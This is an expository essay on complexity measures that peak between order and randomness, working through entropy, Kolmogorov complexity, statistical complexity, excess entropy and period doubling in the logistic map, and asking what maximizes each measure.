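# Complexity measures that peak between order and randomness, and what maximizes them

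## What these measures are for, and how to test them as targets

Since the 1980s, physicists and computer scientists have used the term "complexity measure" for a number that describes how organized something is. Designers of these measures want them to be low for a crystal, whose atoms repeat one pattern, and for a gas, whose molecules move at random, but high for things such as organisms and books. Many such measures exist, and Wiesner and Ladyman (2020) note in *Measuring complexity* that the list is still growing.

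The wish for a complexity measure comes mostly from physics. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett looked for the quantity that increases when matter organizes itself, and found that thermodynamics does not supply it. Free energy fails, for example, because a vat of nitroglycerine has more of it than a human body. Aaronson's *The First Law of Complexodynamics* discusses a related puzzle from the physicist Sean Carroll, which is why the "interestingness" of a closed system seems to rise and then fall while its entropy only rises. The statistician Cosma Shalizi lists more modest uses in his notebook page *Complexity Measures* (1999), such as deciding whether any organism is more complex than a hurricane. He is critical of the results so far because hardly any of the proposed measures is connected to another variable in a theory of how things become complex.

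### Why coin flips beat prose

Most people would call a million bits of English prose (about 125,000 characters in the usual eight-bit code) more organized than a million zeros or a record of a million fair coin flips. Yet both standard measures of information are highest for the coin flips.

Shannon entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, of a draw from a probability distribution. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

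For sequences, the relevant quantity is the entropy rate, the uncertainty per symbol that remains once the whole past is known. Suppose each symbol of a binary sequence copies its predecessor nine times in ten. Zeros and ones are equally common overall, so a symbol seen alone has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the previous symbol is known, this falls to 0.47 bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A block of L symbols has an entropy of 1 + 0.47(L − 1) bits, so the entropy per symbol approaches the entropy rate of 0.47 bits as L grows.

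A source that produces only zeros has an entropy rate of 0, and fair coin flips have 1 bit per symbol, the maximum for a binary sequence. English falls between them because spelling and grammar make the next letter partly predictable. This predictability greatly reduces the number of likely strings. In *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*, Kontoyiannis (2025) considers a monkey that types at random but produces only statistically typical English, and estimates that it would reach "Better three hours too soon than a minute too late" in about 73,000 years, or about 7 × 10¹² keystrokes at three per second. For an unrestricted monkey with 26 letters and a space bar, there are about 4 × 10⁷¹ equally likely strings as long as that quotation.

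Kolmogorov complexity is defined without probabilities. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string on some fixed general-purpose computer, and changing the computer changes this length by at most a constant. The zeros can be printed by a program that prints "0" a million times. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program is a small overhead. For the coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string and copies it out. Fewer than 2^(1,000,000 − 10) programs are more than ten bits shorter than the string, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one million-bit string in a thousand has such a program. The prose again falls in between, since ordinary compression software shrinks English text to less than half its size.

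The two measures agree here because of Brudno's theorem, which Shalizi cites in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. It states that for almost every sequence from an ergodic source (one whose long-run frequencies settle down), Kolmogorov complexity grows at the entropy rate. The measures can still differ on a single string. Feldman (2006), in *Some Thoughts on Complexity Measures*, gives the example of the binary digits of π, whose block frequencies look like those of coin flips, with an entropy rate of 1, but which a fairly short program can print.

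No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a second program could run it on every string in turn and print the first string whose complexity exceeds some enormous threshold. Writing down the threshold takes few bits, so if the threshold is large enough, the second program's length in bits is below it. The second program would then print a string that supposedly has no program that short, which is a contradiction. Compression software gives upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, but beyond some point no method can prove that a particular string has no shorter program.

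Bennett concludes that both quantities measure randomness. An organized object contains less information than a random one of the same length because it has to function or mean something, and the information it does contain reflects what those requirements left open. For instance, much of the information in a genome records evolutionary accidents that could have gone another way.

### The one-hump criterion

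The usual remedy is to require that complexity be small for both complete regularity and complete randomness and peak somewhere in between. Majtey, Román-Roldán and Lamberti call this the "one hump property" in *A complexity measure for symbolic sequences and applications to DNA*. They use a perfect crystal and an ideal gas as the two extremes, as López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet did at the start of *A Statistical Measure of Complexity* (1995). In *Statistical complexity from fluctuations in the information content* (2026), Mendes, Picoli and Curado still count the property among the "widely accepted" criteria and propose a new measure that meets it.

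"Perfect order" can mean any periodic sequence or only a constant one. Feldman and Crutchfield point out in *Measures of Statistical Complexity* that every periodic sequence has an entropy rate of zero, whether it repeats after one symbol or after 1,729. Both are perfectly predictable, but the second takes more memory to produce. Measures said to peak between order and randomness differ in whether they assign zero to both sequences or only to the constant one.

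One way to make a complexity measure peak between order and randomness is to multiply a measure of order by a measure of disorder, because the product is zero when either factor is zero. The simplest version defines disorder Δ as entropy divided by its maximum, order as 1 − Δ, and complexity as Δ(1 − Δ). *Self-Organized Criticality* generalizes this to Δ^α(1 − Δ)^β, with constants α and β. This function peaks at Δ = α/(α + β), so exponents of 1 and 1 put the peak at one half, and exponents of 1 and 3 put it at one quarter. Choosing the exponents therefore determines which level of disorder scores highest before any object is measured. The method remains popular. For example, *Finding the Edge of Chaos in a Ferromagnet* (2026) scores images by the geometric mean of a "structural order" and a "structural disorder".

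The other way is to describe only an object's regularities and leave out the randomness. Gell-Mann and Lloyd define effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of an entity's regularities. A string of zeros has one regularity, which takes a few words to state. For coin flips, it is enough to say that the symbols are independent and equally likely. A description of English prose has to include a vocabulary and a grammar, which takes much longer. The low scores for order and randomness therefore follow from the definition and don't have to be built in separately. The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as a regularity and what is incidental detail, and that decision can depend on what the observer knows. In a recorded interview, Gell-Mann imagines someone who takes the second million bits of π for random until a hint reveals what they are. Their effective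 complexity is low both before the hint, when they all seem random, and after it, when a short description of π accounts for them all.

Sophistication and statistical complexity also keep the regular part and drop the rest, sophistication for single strings and statistical complexity for processes. Logical depth instead measures how long the shortest programs for a string take to run. That time is short both for the zeros, which a loop can print, and for the coin flips, which the program just copies out.

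Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008), in *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, observe that several authors have constrained complexity only by requiring it to be zero at perfect order and at complete randomness, which they consider too little. They want a measure to describe fairly directly how a system's correlations are organized, and its relation to entropy to be calculated afterward. That seems right, because infinitely many curves are zero at both ends, including ones that have nothing to do with organization. The popular idea of the "edge of chaos", that complexity peaks at a boundary between order and disorder, rests on the same sketched curve.

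### What competes, and at what size

The measures do not all score the same kind of thing.

| Measure | What it scores | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical complexity | A process | Bits of memory needed for optimal prediction |
| LMC complexity | A probability distribution | Entropy times distance from the uniform distribution |
| Complexity–entropy plane | The distribution of short rank-order patterns in a time series | Two coordinates, entropy and a complexity |
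| Logical depth | A single string | Computing steps |
| Effective complexity | A single object, once someone has settled what counts as regular | Bits that describe the regularities |
| Sophistication | A single string | Bits in the model, when a description consists of a model plus details |
| Physical complexity | A population in an environment | Bits of information about that environment |

The difference matters for a claim such as "this book is complex". Shannon's theory assigns information to an ensemble of possible messages, not to any single message. *Randomness*, a chapter on algorithmic information, gives this gap as the reason for Kolmogorov's definition. To give a single book an LMC score, someone must first turn it into a distribution, for instance by counting letters. Shuffling the book's letters would then leave the score unchanged.

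Physical systems need a similar translation. Dehghani (2025), in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, argues that a coarse-graining, a rule that lumps detailed states into broader ones, has to come before any split into regular and random. Zuchowski (2012), in *Disentangling Complexity from Randomness and Chaos*, scores five model systems under two coarse-grainings and shows that the choice can change which system scores higher. Under the first, cellular automaton 110 (a row of cells that update by a fixed rule and produce intricate moving patterns) scores 0.0136, and the Kac ring, a toy model of a gas settling into equilibrium, scores 0.0046. Under the second, the automaton drops to 0.0051 and the ring scores slightly higher, at 0.0053.

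A maximizer, the object that scores highest, is defined only relative to a set of candidates of a specified size. For example, Mendes and colleagues define complexity as the variance of the surprise, −ln p, across outcomes. They then compare distributions in which one state has probability p and the others share the remainder equally. With two states the best p is 0.917 and the score is 0.439. With ten states the best p is 0.790 and the score is 2.058, and with a trillion states they are 0.539 and about 192. The most complex distribution therefore depends on the number of states, and the top score grows without bound as that number increases. *A Unified Discrete and Continuous Theory of Core-Halo Complexity Maximizers* (2026) reports that, for another family of measures, the maximizer always has one "core" and one "halo", but their weights also depend on the number of states.

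Processes have the same difficulty. Feldman and Crutchfield note that excess entropy, the information a process's past shares with its future, equals log₂ P for a sequence of period P. A period of a thousand gives about 10 bits and a period of a million about 20. No period maximizes excess entropy, because a longer one always gives more.

### From indicator to goal

Most of these measures began as indicators, used to learn about systems that were not built to score high on them. Feldman and Crutchfield recommend keeping to that use. They say physicists do not usually look for the distribution that maximizes the specific heat of a finite system, but watch how specific heat changes with temperature. The variance of surprise works well as an indicator. In the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, it peaks exactly at the temperature where the grid passes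 from ordered to disordered. A search for its highest score turned up a coin that lands on one side 91.7 percent of the time, but that result does not make the variance less useful as an indicator.

A complexity measure must meet a higher standard as a goal than as a description, because maximizing it can lead to cases where it no longer tracks the property that made it useful. This has some relevance beyond physics. In *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) asked whether the theory of computation could be used to determine, without reference to human tastes, what a civilization ought to preserve. One can test a measure as a target by finding what maximizes it and asking three questions about the result.

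One test is whether something that scores high on the measure can be described briefly or built quickly. Bennett used a test of this kind to reject a measure he otherwise liked, the information that distant parts of an object share. Smashing a pane of glass with a hammer takes a second, but it leaves fragments with matching random surfaces, so two spoonfuls of the powder share a great deal of information. He wanted a quantity that can grow only slowly. Having a short description is different from being quick to build. For example, a short program can compute the second million digits of π, but nobody has found one that is both short and fast.

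One test of a measure as a target is whether it rewards repetition. Bennett remarks that one bacterium seems far more complex than none, and only slightly less complex than the bottle full of descendants it soon produces. Many measures do not behave this way. The variance of surprise adds up over independent parts, so a thousand independent copies of a system score a thousand times as much as one. Mendes and colleagues count this as a merit, which it is for thermodynamics, because heat capacity adds up in the same way. But when the variance is used as a target, copying becomes the easiest way to raise the score. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) says that measures that grow with size and measures that do not each have their uses.

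One way to test a measure as a target is to check whether something can score high without the structure the measure's designers had in mind. For long binary sequences, the simple product becomes h(1 − h), where h is the entropy rate, and it peaks at 0.25 when h = 0.5. A coin that lands heads 11 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.50 bits per flip, so a long record of independent flips reaches the maximum, although it contains no correlations. Feldman and Crutchfield hold that such a collection should have zero complexity, however many flips it contains.

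## Statistical complexity: the memory needed for prediction

Statistical complexity is the number of bits about a process's past that someone must store to predict its future as well as possible. A record of independent coin flips scores zero, whatever the coin's bias, because past flips don't help predict later ones. Shalizi (2010), in *Quantitative Complexity Measures*, traces the idea to the physicist Peter Grassberger, who described it in words in 1986, and says that James Crutchfield and Karl Young made it precise in 1989.

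### Building an epsilon-machine

One example is a binary process in which the symbol after a 1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the symbol after a 0 is always 1. Two zeros therefore never occur in a row. A typical stretch is 1101011101.

The calculation starts by grouping pasts into causal states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for the whole future. Wiesner and Ladyman remark that the name is a little unfortunate, because it implies no causality in a strict sense. In this process only the last symbol matters, so there are two causal states. State A contains every past that ends in 1, and state B every past that ends in 0. Wiesner and Ladyman's formula compares only the probabilities for the next symbol, which is not enough in general. In the sequence 0001 repeated, the next symbol is certain to be 0 after both 10 and 100, but the next 1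 is three steps away after 10 and two steps away after 100.

From state A, a 1 leads back to A and a 0 leads to B, each with probability 1/2. From B, the next symbol is always 1, which leads to A. The causal states and their transitions make up the epsilon-machine. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) shows that no smaller model predicts equally well.

The process enters B only from A, and only half the time, so in the long run it is in B half as often as in A. The probabilities are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

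Statistical complexity, written C, is the Shannon entropy of these probabilities:

C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits.

The entropy rate can also be calculated from the machine. The next symbol has 1 bit of uncertainty in state A and none in state B, for an average of 2/3 of a bit per symbol.

For a fair coin, every past gives the same predictions, so there is only one causal state and C = 0. A constant sequence also has one state, so C = 0 again. The sequence 01 repeated has two states, one for each position in the cycle, and each has probability 1/2, so C = 1 bit. That bit records whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1.

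### How much of the memory shows up later

The excess entropy E is the information that the past shares with the future. It can be computed from the entropy H(L) of blocks of L symbols. For long blocks, H(L) follows a straight line, E + hL, whose slope h is the entropy rate and whose intercept is E. In the previous section's process, where each symbol copies its predecessor nine times in ten, the block entropy is 1 + 0.47(L − 1), or 0.53 + 0.47L, so the excess entropy is 0.53 bits. Feldman and colleagues describe E as the "cost of amnesia" because an observer who has learned to predict a process and then forgets everything will find the following symbols E bits more surprising in total.

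Excess entropy E, the information that the past shares with the future, can never exceed statistical complexity C, the entropy of the causal state. The causal state retains everything in the past that bears on the future, so it shares as much information with the future as the whole past does. No variable can share more information than its own entropy, so E is at most C. Shalizi writes that getting m bits of prediction requires at least m bits of state, and calls the ratio E/C the efficiency of prediction.

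| Process | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Excess entropy (bits) | Statistical complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 repeated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No two zeros in a row | 0.667 | 0.252 | 0.918 |
| Each symbol copies its predecessor nine times in ten | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1 |

The process without double zeros has an efficiency of only 27 percent. *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics* (Tan, Terno and colleagues, 2014) explains this kind of inefficiency. A predictor has to store whether the process is in state A or B, because the state affects the odds of the next symbol. But if that symbol is a 1, the process goes to state A from either state, so no later observation can reveal which state came before.

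### What scores highest

With N causal states, C is at most log₂ N, a maximum it reaches when all the states are equally likely. A cycle of period N reaches this maximum because it visits each of its N states once per period. Its excess entropy is also log₂ N, because either the past or the future is enough to determine the position in the cycle.

A process that produces a single 1 every 1,048,576 steps and zeros the rest of the time has a statistical complexity of 20 bits, more than twenty times that of the process without double zeros. To know when the next 1 is due, a predictor has to count the zeros since the last 1. That count can take 1,048,576, or 2²⁰, different values, so storing it takes 20 bits.

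Shalizi lists an equivalent formula that helps explain this result, in which statistical complexity is the logarithm of the typical time (the geometric mean) a process takes to return to its current state. Processes that take a long time to return to the same state therefore score high, and the simplest of these is a process that counts.

Statistical complexity is a poor target to maximize because a very simple program can score high. A program that counts to 1,048,576, prints a 1 and starts again fits on one line and scores 20 bits. Changing the number to about a billion adds a few characters and raises the score to 30 bits. As with excess entropy, no cycle has the highest score, because a longer one always scores higher, and for some processes with infinitely many causal states the score is infinite. The structure can also be hard to detect. Someone who watches a million steps of the billion-step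 cycle has about one chance in a thousand of seeing a 1.

The symbols inside the cycle don't affect statistical complexity either. Okamoto (2016), in *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory*, objects that the measure depends only on how often each state occurs and ignores the complexity of the output. A book of 1,048,576 characters, repeated forever, has a statistical complexity of 20 bits, the same as the lone 1 among zeros. Shuffling the book's letters leaves the value at 20 bits, unless the shuffled text happens to consist of a shorter repeating cycle.

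Independent copies of a process add to the statistical complexity, because a predictor has to track each one separately. A thousand independent runs of the process without double zeros have a statistical complexity of 918 bits. Copies that run in lockstep add nothing, because anyone who knows the state of one knows the state of the others.

### Does it reward order?

*The Calculi of Emergence* presents statistical complexity as a measure that peaks between order and randomness. Ideal random processes score zero, simple periodic ones score low, and the complex processes between these extremes score higher. Wiesner and Ladyman reply that statistical complexity increases steadily with order. They argue that, for a given number of states, a perfectly periodic sequence has the highest score. Deviations from the cycle generally make some states more common than others, which lowers the score, while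 a longer period raises it. They conclude that statistical complexity measures the order a system produces, as well as the system's own memory.

Their argument holds when randomness disturbs the timing of the cycle. A cycle of three states scores log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. If the process instead has a probability of 1/2 of staying in one of the states at each step, it spends half its time there and a quarter in each of the others, and the score falls to 1.5 bits.

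But randomness need not disturb the timing of a cycle. Suppose that at one step the process produces a 0 or a 1 by a fair coin flip, and that both outcomes lead to the same next state. The process still visits every state once per lap, so its excess entropy doesn't change, although the sequence is no longer fully predictable. For example, a five-step cycle with three coin flips has an entropy rate of 3/5, but the same excess entropy as a strictly periodic sequence of period 5, log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Feldman and colleagues, who study such cycles with any number of random steps, listed the 35,186 distinct binary epsilon-machines with five states and only fair branchings. They give log₂ 5 as the greatest excess entropy among them, and both kinds of cycle reach this maximum.

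The extreme case of this construction is a second maximizer that looks nothing like the first. Every step of the million-step cycle is a fair coin flip except one, where the symbol is always 1. The entropy rate is 0.999999 bits per symbol, and the statistical complexity is still 20 bits. Someone who knew the period could find the fixed position by watching about thirty cycles, because by then hardly any other position would have shown a 1 every time. Without knowing the period, an observer would probably take the sequence for noise.

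Wiesner and Ladyman are right that perfect cycles reach the maximum statistical complexity for their number of states, but statistical complexity does not rise steadily with order. With the number of states fixed, processes with almost any entropy rate can reach the same maximum. Statistical complexity depends on how many different situations a predictor has to tell apart and how evenly the process divides its time among them. This supports the other half of their conclusion, that it measures memory.

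### When the process can look back only a few symbols

The lone 1 among a million zeros depends on events a very long way back. One might hope to exclude such cases by considering only processes whose next symbol depends on the last R symbols. For binary processes of this kind, Feldman and colleagues use the bound

E ≤ R(1 − h).

Since only the last R symbols matter for prediction, E is the information that one block of R symbols shares with the next. This equals the entropy of a block, H(R), minus the uncertainty that remains about it once the preceding block is known. Each of the R new symbols contributes h bits to that uncertainty, so E = H(R) − Rh. There are 2^R binary words of length R, so H(R) is at most R bits, and therefore E ≤ R − Rh.

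The largest possible value is therefore R bits. To reach it, a process must have an entropy rate of zero, which makes the sequence periodic, and all words of length R must be equally common. A cycle that contains every R-symbol word exactly once satisfies both conditions. For R = 3, one such cycle is 00010111 repeated. Its successive three-symbol words, wrapping from the end back to the beginning, are 000, 001, 010, 101, 011, 111, 110 and 100. Each word determines the next symbol, and the period is 8, so the excess entropy and the statistical complexity are both 3 bits.

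Limiting R lowers the score of a cycle with a single 1. When R is 3, the longest such cycle is 0001, which scores 2 bits. When R is 20, the longest has period 21 and scores 4.4 bits, compared with 20 bits for a cycle that contains every 20-symbol word. The highest-scoring cycles are also easy to produce. One can start with R zeros and keep adding 1s, adding a 0 only where a 1 would repeat an R-symbol word that has already occurred. Counting all words up to length R would not distinguish the result from coin flips, since words of the same length occur equally often.

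Under this restriction, then, excess entropy is greatest at zero randomness. Samples drawn by Feldman and colleagues agree with this. All 100,000 random processes they generated with two symbols of memory lay under the line E = 2 − 2h. A sample of 1,000 cellular automata, from a family of about 4.3 billion, also showed no peak at intermediate entropy, and its upper edge fell as entropy rose. But whether such a peak appears depends on the family of processes. In the two-dimensional Ising model, as temperature varies, excess entropy peaks near the transition from order to disorder, at an entropy of about 0.57 bits per site.

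### A full bit for a barely biased choice

Statistical complexity can also jump when a process changes only slightly, a weakness that excess entropy largely avoids. Tan and colleagues consider a coin in a box that is shaken at each step, which turns the coin over with probability q. If q is exactly 0.5, the results are fair coin flips and C = 0. If q is 0.51, the last result slightly changes the odds of the next one. Pasts that end in heads and pasts that end in tails now give different predictions, so they form two causal states. By symmetry, each has probability 1/2, so C = 1 bit.

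Statistical complexity therefore jumps from 0 to 1 bit however small the dependence is. At q = 0.51, the entropy rate is 0.9997 bits, and it takes roughly 10,000 flips for the excess of changes to reach two standard deviations above chance. Statistical complexity is also 1 bit for the process in which each flip copies the previous one nine times in ten, even though its long runs are obvious. Excess entropy distinguishes the two processes, at 0.0003 bits for the first and 0.53 bits for the second.

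A longer memory makes the exploit worse. If the next symbol depends on the last 20, each of the 1,048,576 possible words can have its own slight bias. A short formula can assign these biases by setting the probability of a 1 to 0.49 + 0.02k/1,048,576, where k is the word read as a binary number. Each word then gives a different probability for the next symbol, so each is a separate causal state. The probabilities all lie between 0.49 and 0.51, which keeps the entropy rate above 0.9997 bits. The statistical complexity is at least 19.99 bits, while the bound above limits the excess entropy to 0.006 bits. Confirming all the biases from data would require about 10,000 occurrences of each word, or ten billion flips.

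This trick doesn't work on excess entropy, but the cycle of coin flips with one fixed symbol does. In that cycle the position persists forever, so the past shares 20 bits with the future, even though each lap reveals very little about the position.

The jump is less abrupt with finite data, because software that estimates an epsilon-machine merges states it cannot tell apart. Bartlett, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Planetary Complexity and Potential Agnostic Biosignatures using Epsilon Machines*, added random noise to records of the light reflected by a planet. The estimated complexity fell slowly until noise made up about 10 percent of the signal, and faster after that. Tiny dependences therefore inflate the estimate less easily than the exact quantity, but the estimate also depends on the amount of data and the threshold the software uses to distinguish states.

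### Quantum models

Tan and colleagues address this by storing the causal states in a quantum system. A classical memory holds A and B as fully distinct states, even when their predictions hardly differ. Quantum states can overlap, so that no measurement reliably distinguishes them, and a mixture of overlapping states has a lower entropy than a mixture of distinct ones. Tan and colleagues encode each causal state as a superposition of the possible next steps, weighted by the square roots of their probabilities, so states with similar predictions overlap almost completely.

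For the coin in the box, the overlap is c = 2√(q(1 − q)). The quantum version of the score, C_q, is the entropy of a coin with probabilities (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. At q = 0.51 the overlap is 0.9998, and C_q is only 0.0015 bits. As q approaches 0.5, C_q falls smoothly to zero.

| Process | Excess entropy (bits) | C_q (bits) | C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each symbol copies its predecessor nine times in ten | 0.531 | 0.722 | 1 |
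| No two zeros in a row | 0.252 | 0.550 | 0.918 |
| Coin that turns over with probability 0.51 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 1 |
| Fair coin flips | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues don't treat C_q as final. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether their models were the simplest possible quantum ones. They also accept that how complex a process looks now depends on which theory of information the observer uses.

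The fix is also partial. The scheme encodes only one step ahead, so two states overlap only if some symbol leads from both to the same next state. In the 20-symbol example, only words that differ solely in their oldest symbol overlap. All other pairs remain fully distinct, and C_q is still about 19 bits. An encoding would have to cover 20 steps to remove the rest. Cycles gain nothing from quantum storage because each state leads to a different next state, so no states overlap, and the cycle with a lone 1 in a million zeros still needs 20 bits.

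### The case for measuring memory

Crutchfield and his colleagues answer complaints about cycles by saying that statistical complexity measures memory. A sequence of period 1,729 takes more memory to predict than a constant one, so it scores 10.76 bits instead of 0. On this view, a long cycle should score high, and a measure is not flawed because it lacks a peak between order and randomness.

Crutchfield, Feldman and Shalizi criticize formulas that fix in advance how complexity depends on disorder. Their *Comment on “Simple Measure for Complexity”* objects that one such measure depends on disorder in the same way for systems with different structures. For example, a coin that lands heads 14.6 percent of the time and the five-step cycle above with three coin flips both have an entropy rate of 0.6 bits. The product h(1 − h) is 0.24 for both, but statistical complexity is 0 for the coin and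 2.32 bits for the cycle. Distinguishing them is an advantage, since only the cycle has any structure in time.

*Comment on “Inferring Statistical Complexity”* (2017) argues that errors in the founding 1989 paper persist in the later literature. One error concerns a broader family of complexities built on Rényi entropies, which generalize Shannon's. The 1989 paper proposed a connection between these complexities and the Rényi entropies of the process that does not hold in general. The scores above use only Shannon entropy, so this objection does not affect them.

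Statistical complexity has produced some sensible rankings as an indicator. To look for life without assuming anything about alien chemistry, Bartlett and colleagues applied it to changes in a planet's brightness. When they compared the real Earth with simplified versions of it, cloudless worlds with a single type of surface scored lowest and the real Earth scored highest. The real Earth also scored about 50 percent higher than Jupiter, averaged over three wavelengths. The Jupiter comparison is weak evidence about life, because it includes only one inhabited planet and one presumably sterile one, the images of Jupiter were coarser, and the features that raised Earth's score were arguably lifeless ones such as clouds. The results do show that the measure can detect differences in structure from a single fluctuating signal.

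Using a rise in statistical complexity as evidence of organization is riskier. Shalizi proposes that a system organizes itself over some period if its statistical complexity increases and outside influences don't account for the whole increase. Tan and colleagues point out that a process's statistical complexity can rise at every moment as the process approaches complete randomness, and drop to zero only when it becomes completely random. If nothing outside drove the change, such a process would count as organizing itself under Shalizi's definition even while it became more random.

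## The onset of chaos, where simple rules score without limit

Longer cycles always have higher excess entropy, but it is finite for every cycle. Some equally simple rules have infinite excess entropy. The best-known example is at the onset of chaos, where a system's regular cycles give way to unpredictable behavior. This example lends some support to the popular idea that complexity peaks at the "edge of chaos".

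### The edge-of-chaos hypothesis

The phrase "edge of chaos" comes from work on cellular automata by Norman Packard and Christopher Langton around 1990. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) describes both men's experiments and reports an attempt to repeat Packard's.

Packard's automata are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of the three cells on each side. Seven cells can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so a rule is a table with 128 entries, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. For automata like these, Langton's parameter λ is the fraction of entries that are 1. Langton sampled two-dimensional automata and found that, as λ rose from zero, typical behavior changed from frozen patterns to short repeating cycles, then to patterns that stayed irregular for a long time, and finally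 to apparent randomness. He suggested that automata able to compute are most likely to occur at the values of λ that produce long-lived irregular patterns, because computation needs both storage and communication over long distances.

Packard tested this idea by using a genetic algorithm to evolve rules for a task. An automaton had to turn its whole row into 1s if more than half of the cells started as 1, and into 0s otherwise. Since each cell responds only to seven cells, information has to travel along the row. The algorithm repeatedly discarded the worst rules and replaced them with mutated combinations of the others. The initial rules had λ values spread evenly from 0 to 1. After 100 generations, most rules had gathered around 0.23 and 0.83, close to the values where small disturbances start to spread through a typical automaton. Packard concluded that evolution tends to select rules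 near the transition to chaos when a task requires complex computation.

Mitchell and her coauthors got a different result from Packard's. They ran 30 evolutions of 100 generations each, with 100 rules per generation, and scored every rule on 300 random rows of 149 cells. Their final rules clustered around λ values of 0.43 and 0.57. *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, a shorter paper by Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, reports that the ranges of λ containing about 66 percent of Packard's final rules contained only 5 of Mitchell's 3,000.

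They also argue that rules near Packard's two values could not do the task well, because the task treats 0s and 1s alike. A rule with more 0s than 1s in its table will remove 1s from some rows in which 1s have a slight majority, which can produce the wrong answer. A rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had devised for another purpose has λ exactly 1/2 and scored about 0.98, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95.

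This argument is better evidence than the evolved populations. Far more rule tables have about half 1s than any other share, so mutation and recombination push a population toward 1/2. The populations in Mitchell and colleagues' experiment drifted there even with selection turned off. The team never found out why Packard's rules ended up elsewhere, although his program mutated rules more heavily and regularly added new random ones. They conclude that complex computation does not require a λ near the supposed transition, but leave open whether some better-defined transition favors computation.

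Other papers from the early 1990s reported a sharp transition when they plotted complexity against entropy for automata. Feldman and colleagues attribute the transition to the papers' methods. The papers measured the entropy of single cells and the information shared by pairs of cells, and they sampled rules by varying one parameter along a path that favored complex rules.

### Period doubling in the logistic map

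The logistic map, a much simpler system, does have a peak at the onset of chaos. It repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x), where r is a constant of at most 4. We can turn the successive values of x into a binary sequence by writing 1 for each value above 1/2 and 0 for the others.

At r = 3.1, x ends up alternating between 0.765 and 0.558. Both are above 1/2, so the binary sequence is all 1s. At r = 3.3 the two values are 0.824 and 0.479, which gives 10 repeated. At r = 3.5 there are four values, 0.875, 0.383, 0.827 and 0.501, which give 1011 repeated. The period keeps doubling as r rises:

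| r | Repeating block | Period | Excess entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 1011 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.56 | 10111010 | 8 | 3 |
| 3.568 | 1011101010111011 | 16 | 4 |

Excess entropy is the logarithm of the period, so each doubling adds one bit, and statistical complexity rises by the same amount. The binary period doubles at r ≈ 3.2361, 3.4986, 3.5546 and so on. The gaps between these values shrink by a factor of about 4.67 each time, so infinitely many doublings occur before r reaches about 3.5699. Feldman and colleagues give 3.5926 as the onset of chaos, but four chaotic bands merge into two at that value, and the doubling points they list converge to 3.570.

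Feldman and Crutchfield note that excess entropy is infinite at the point where the period doublings accumulate, while the entropy rate is still zero. Crutchfield and Young had shown in 1989 that statistical complexity diverges there too. In *Computation at the Onset of Chaos* (1990), they derived how complexity depends on entropy along the period doublings and along the band mergings on the chaotic side. They also found that finite-state models of the sequence grow without limit at the transition. Context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets, cannot generate the limiting sequences either.

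Moore and Lakdawala (1998) showed in *Queues, Stacks, and Transcendentality at the Transition to Chaos* that a machine whose memory is one queue or two stacks can recognize the sequence at the transition, but not one whose memory is a single stack. A stack returns the most recently stored item first, while a queue returns the oldest.

In this family, complexity does peak at a boundary between order and chaos, but the entropy rate at the peak is zero, the same as for a constant sequence. The peak is also extremely narrow. On the periodic side, r has to be within about 10⁻¹³ of the accumulation point to give a period of 2²⁰ and a score of 20 bits.

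### An infinite score from two replacements

A simple substitution rule also produces the limiting sequence, without any tuning. The rule starts with a 1 and repeatedly replaces every 1 with 10 and every 0 with 11. This gives 1, 10, 1011, 10111010 and so on, the same blocks as in the table. Each block begins with the one before it, so continuing forever defines a single infinite sequence.

Each symbol can also be computed directly from its position. Symbol k is 1 if k can be halved an even number of times before it becomes odd, and 0 otherwise. For example, 12 can be halved twice, so the twelfth symbol is 1. A program that prints the first n symbols needs this short rule and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. The program for the first million symbols is therefore only slightly longer than the one that prints a million zeros.

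The measured excess entropy nevertheless keeps growing with the length of the blocks examined. In the infinite sequence, the pairs 10, 01 and 11 are equally common and 00 never occurs, so the entropy of a two-symbol block is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. For longer blocks, it helps to look at what the replacement does. It puts a 1 in every other position and fills the positions between with the old sequence, its 0s and 1s swapped. A block of 2L symbols therefore contains L symbols of the old sequence, plus one bit that records whether the block starts on one of the automatic 1s. For L of at least 2, a block always reveals that bit, because the old sequence never has two 0s in a row. This gives

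H(2L) = H(L) + 1.

For block lengths L of 2, 4, 8 and so on, the block entropy is exactly log₂(1.5L) bits. It is 10.585 bits for blocks of 1,024 symbols and 20.585 bits for blocks of 1,048,576. Since the entropy rate is zero, the excess entropy estimated from blocks of a given length equals their entropy, which grows without limit as the blocks get longer.

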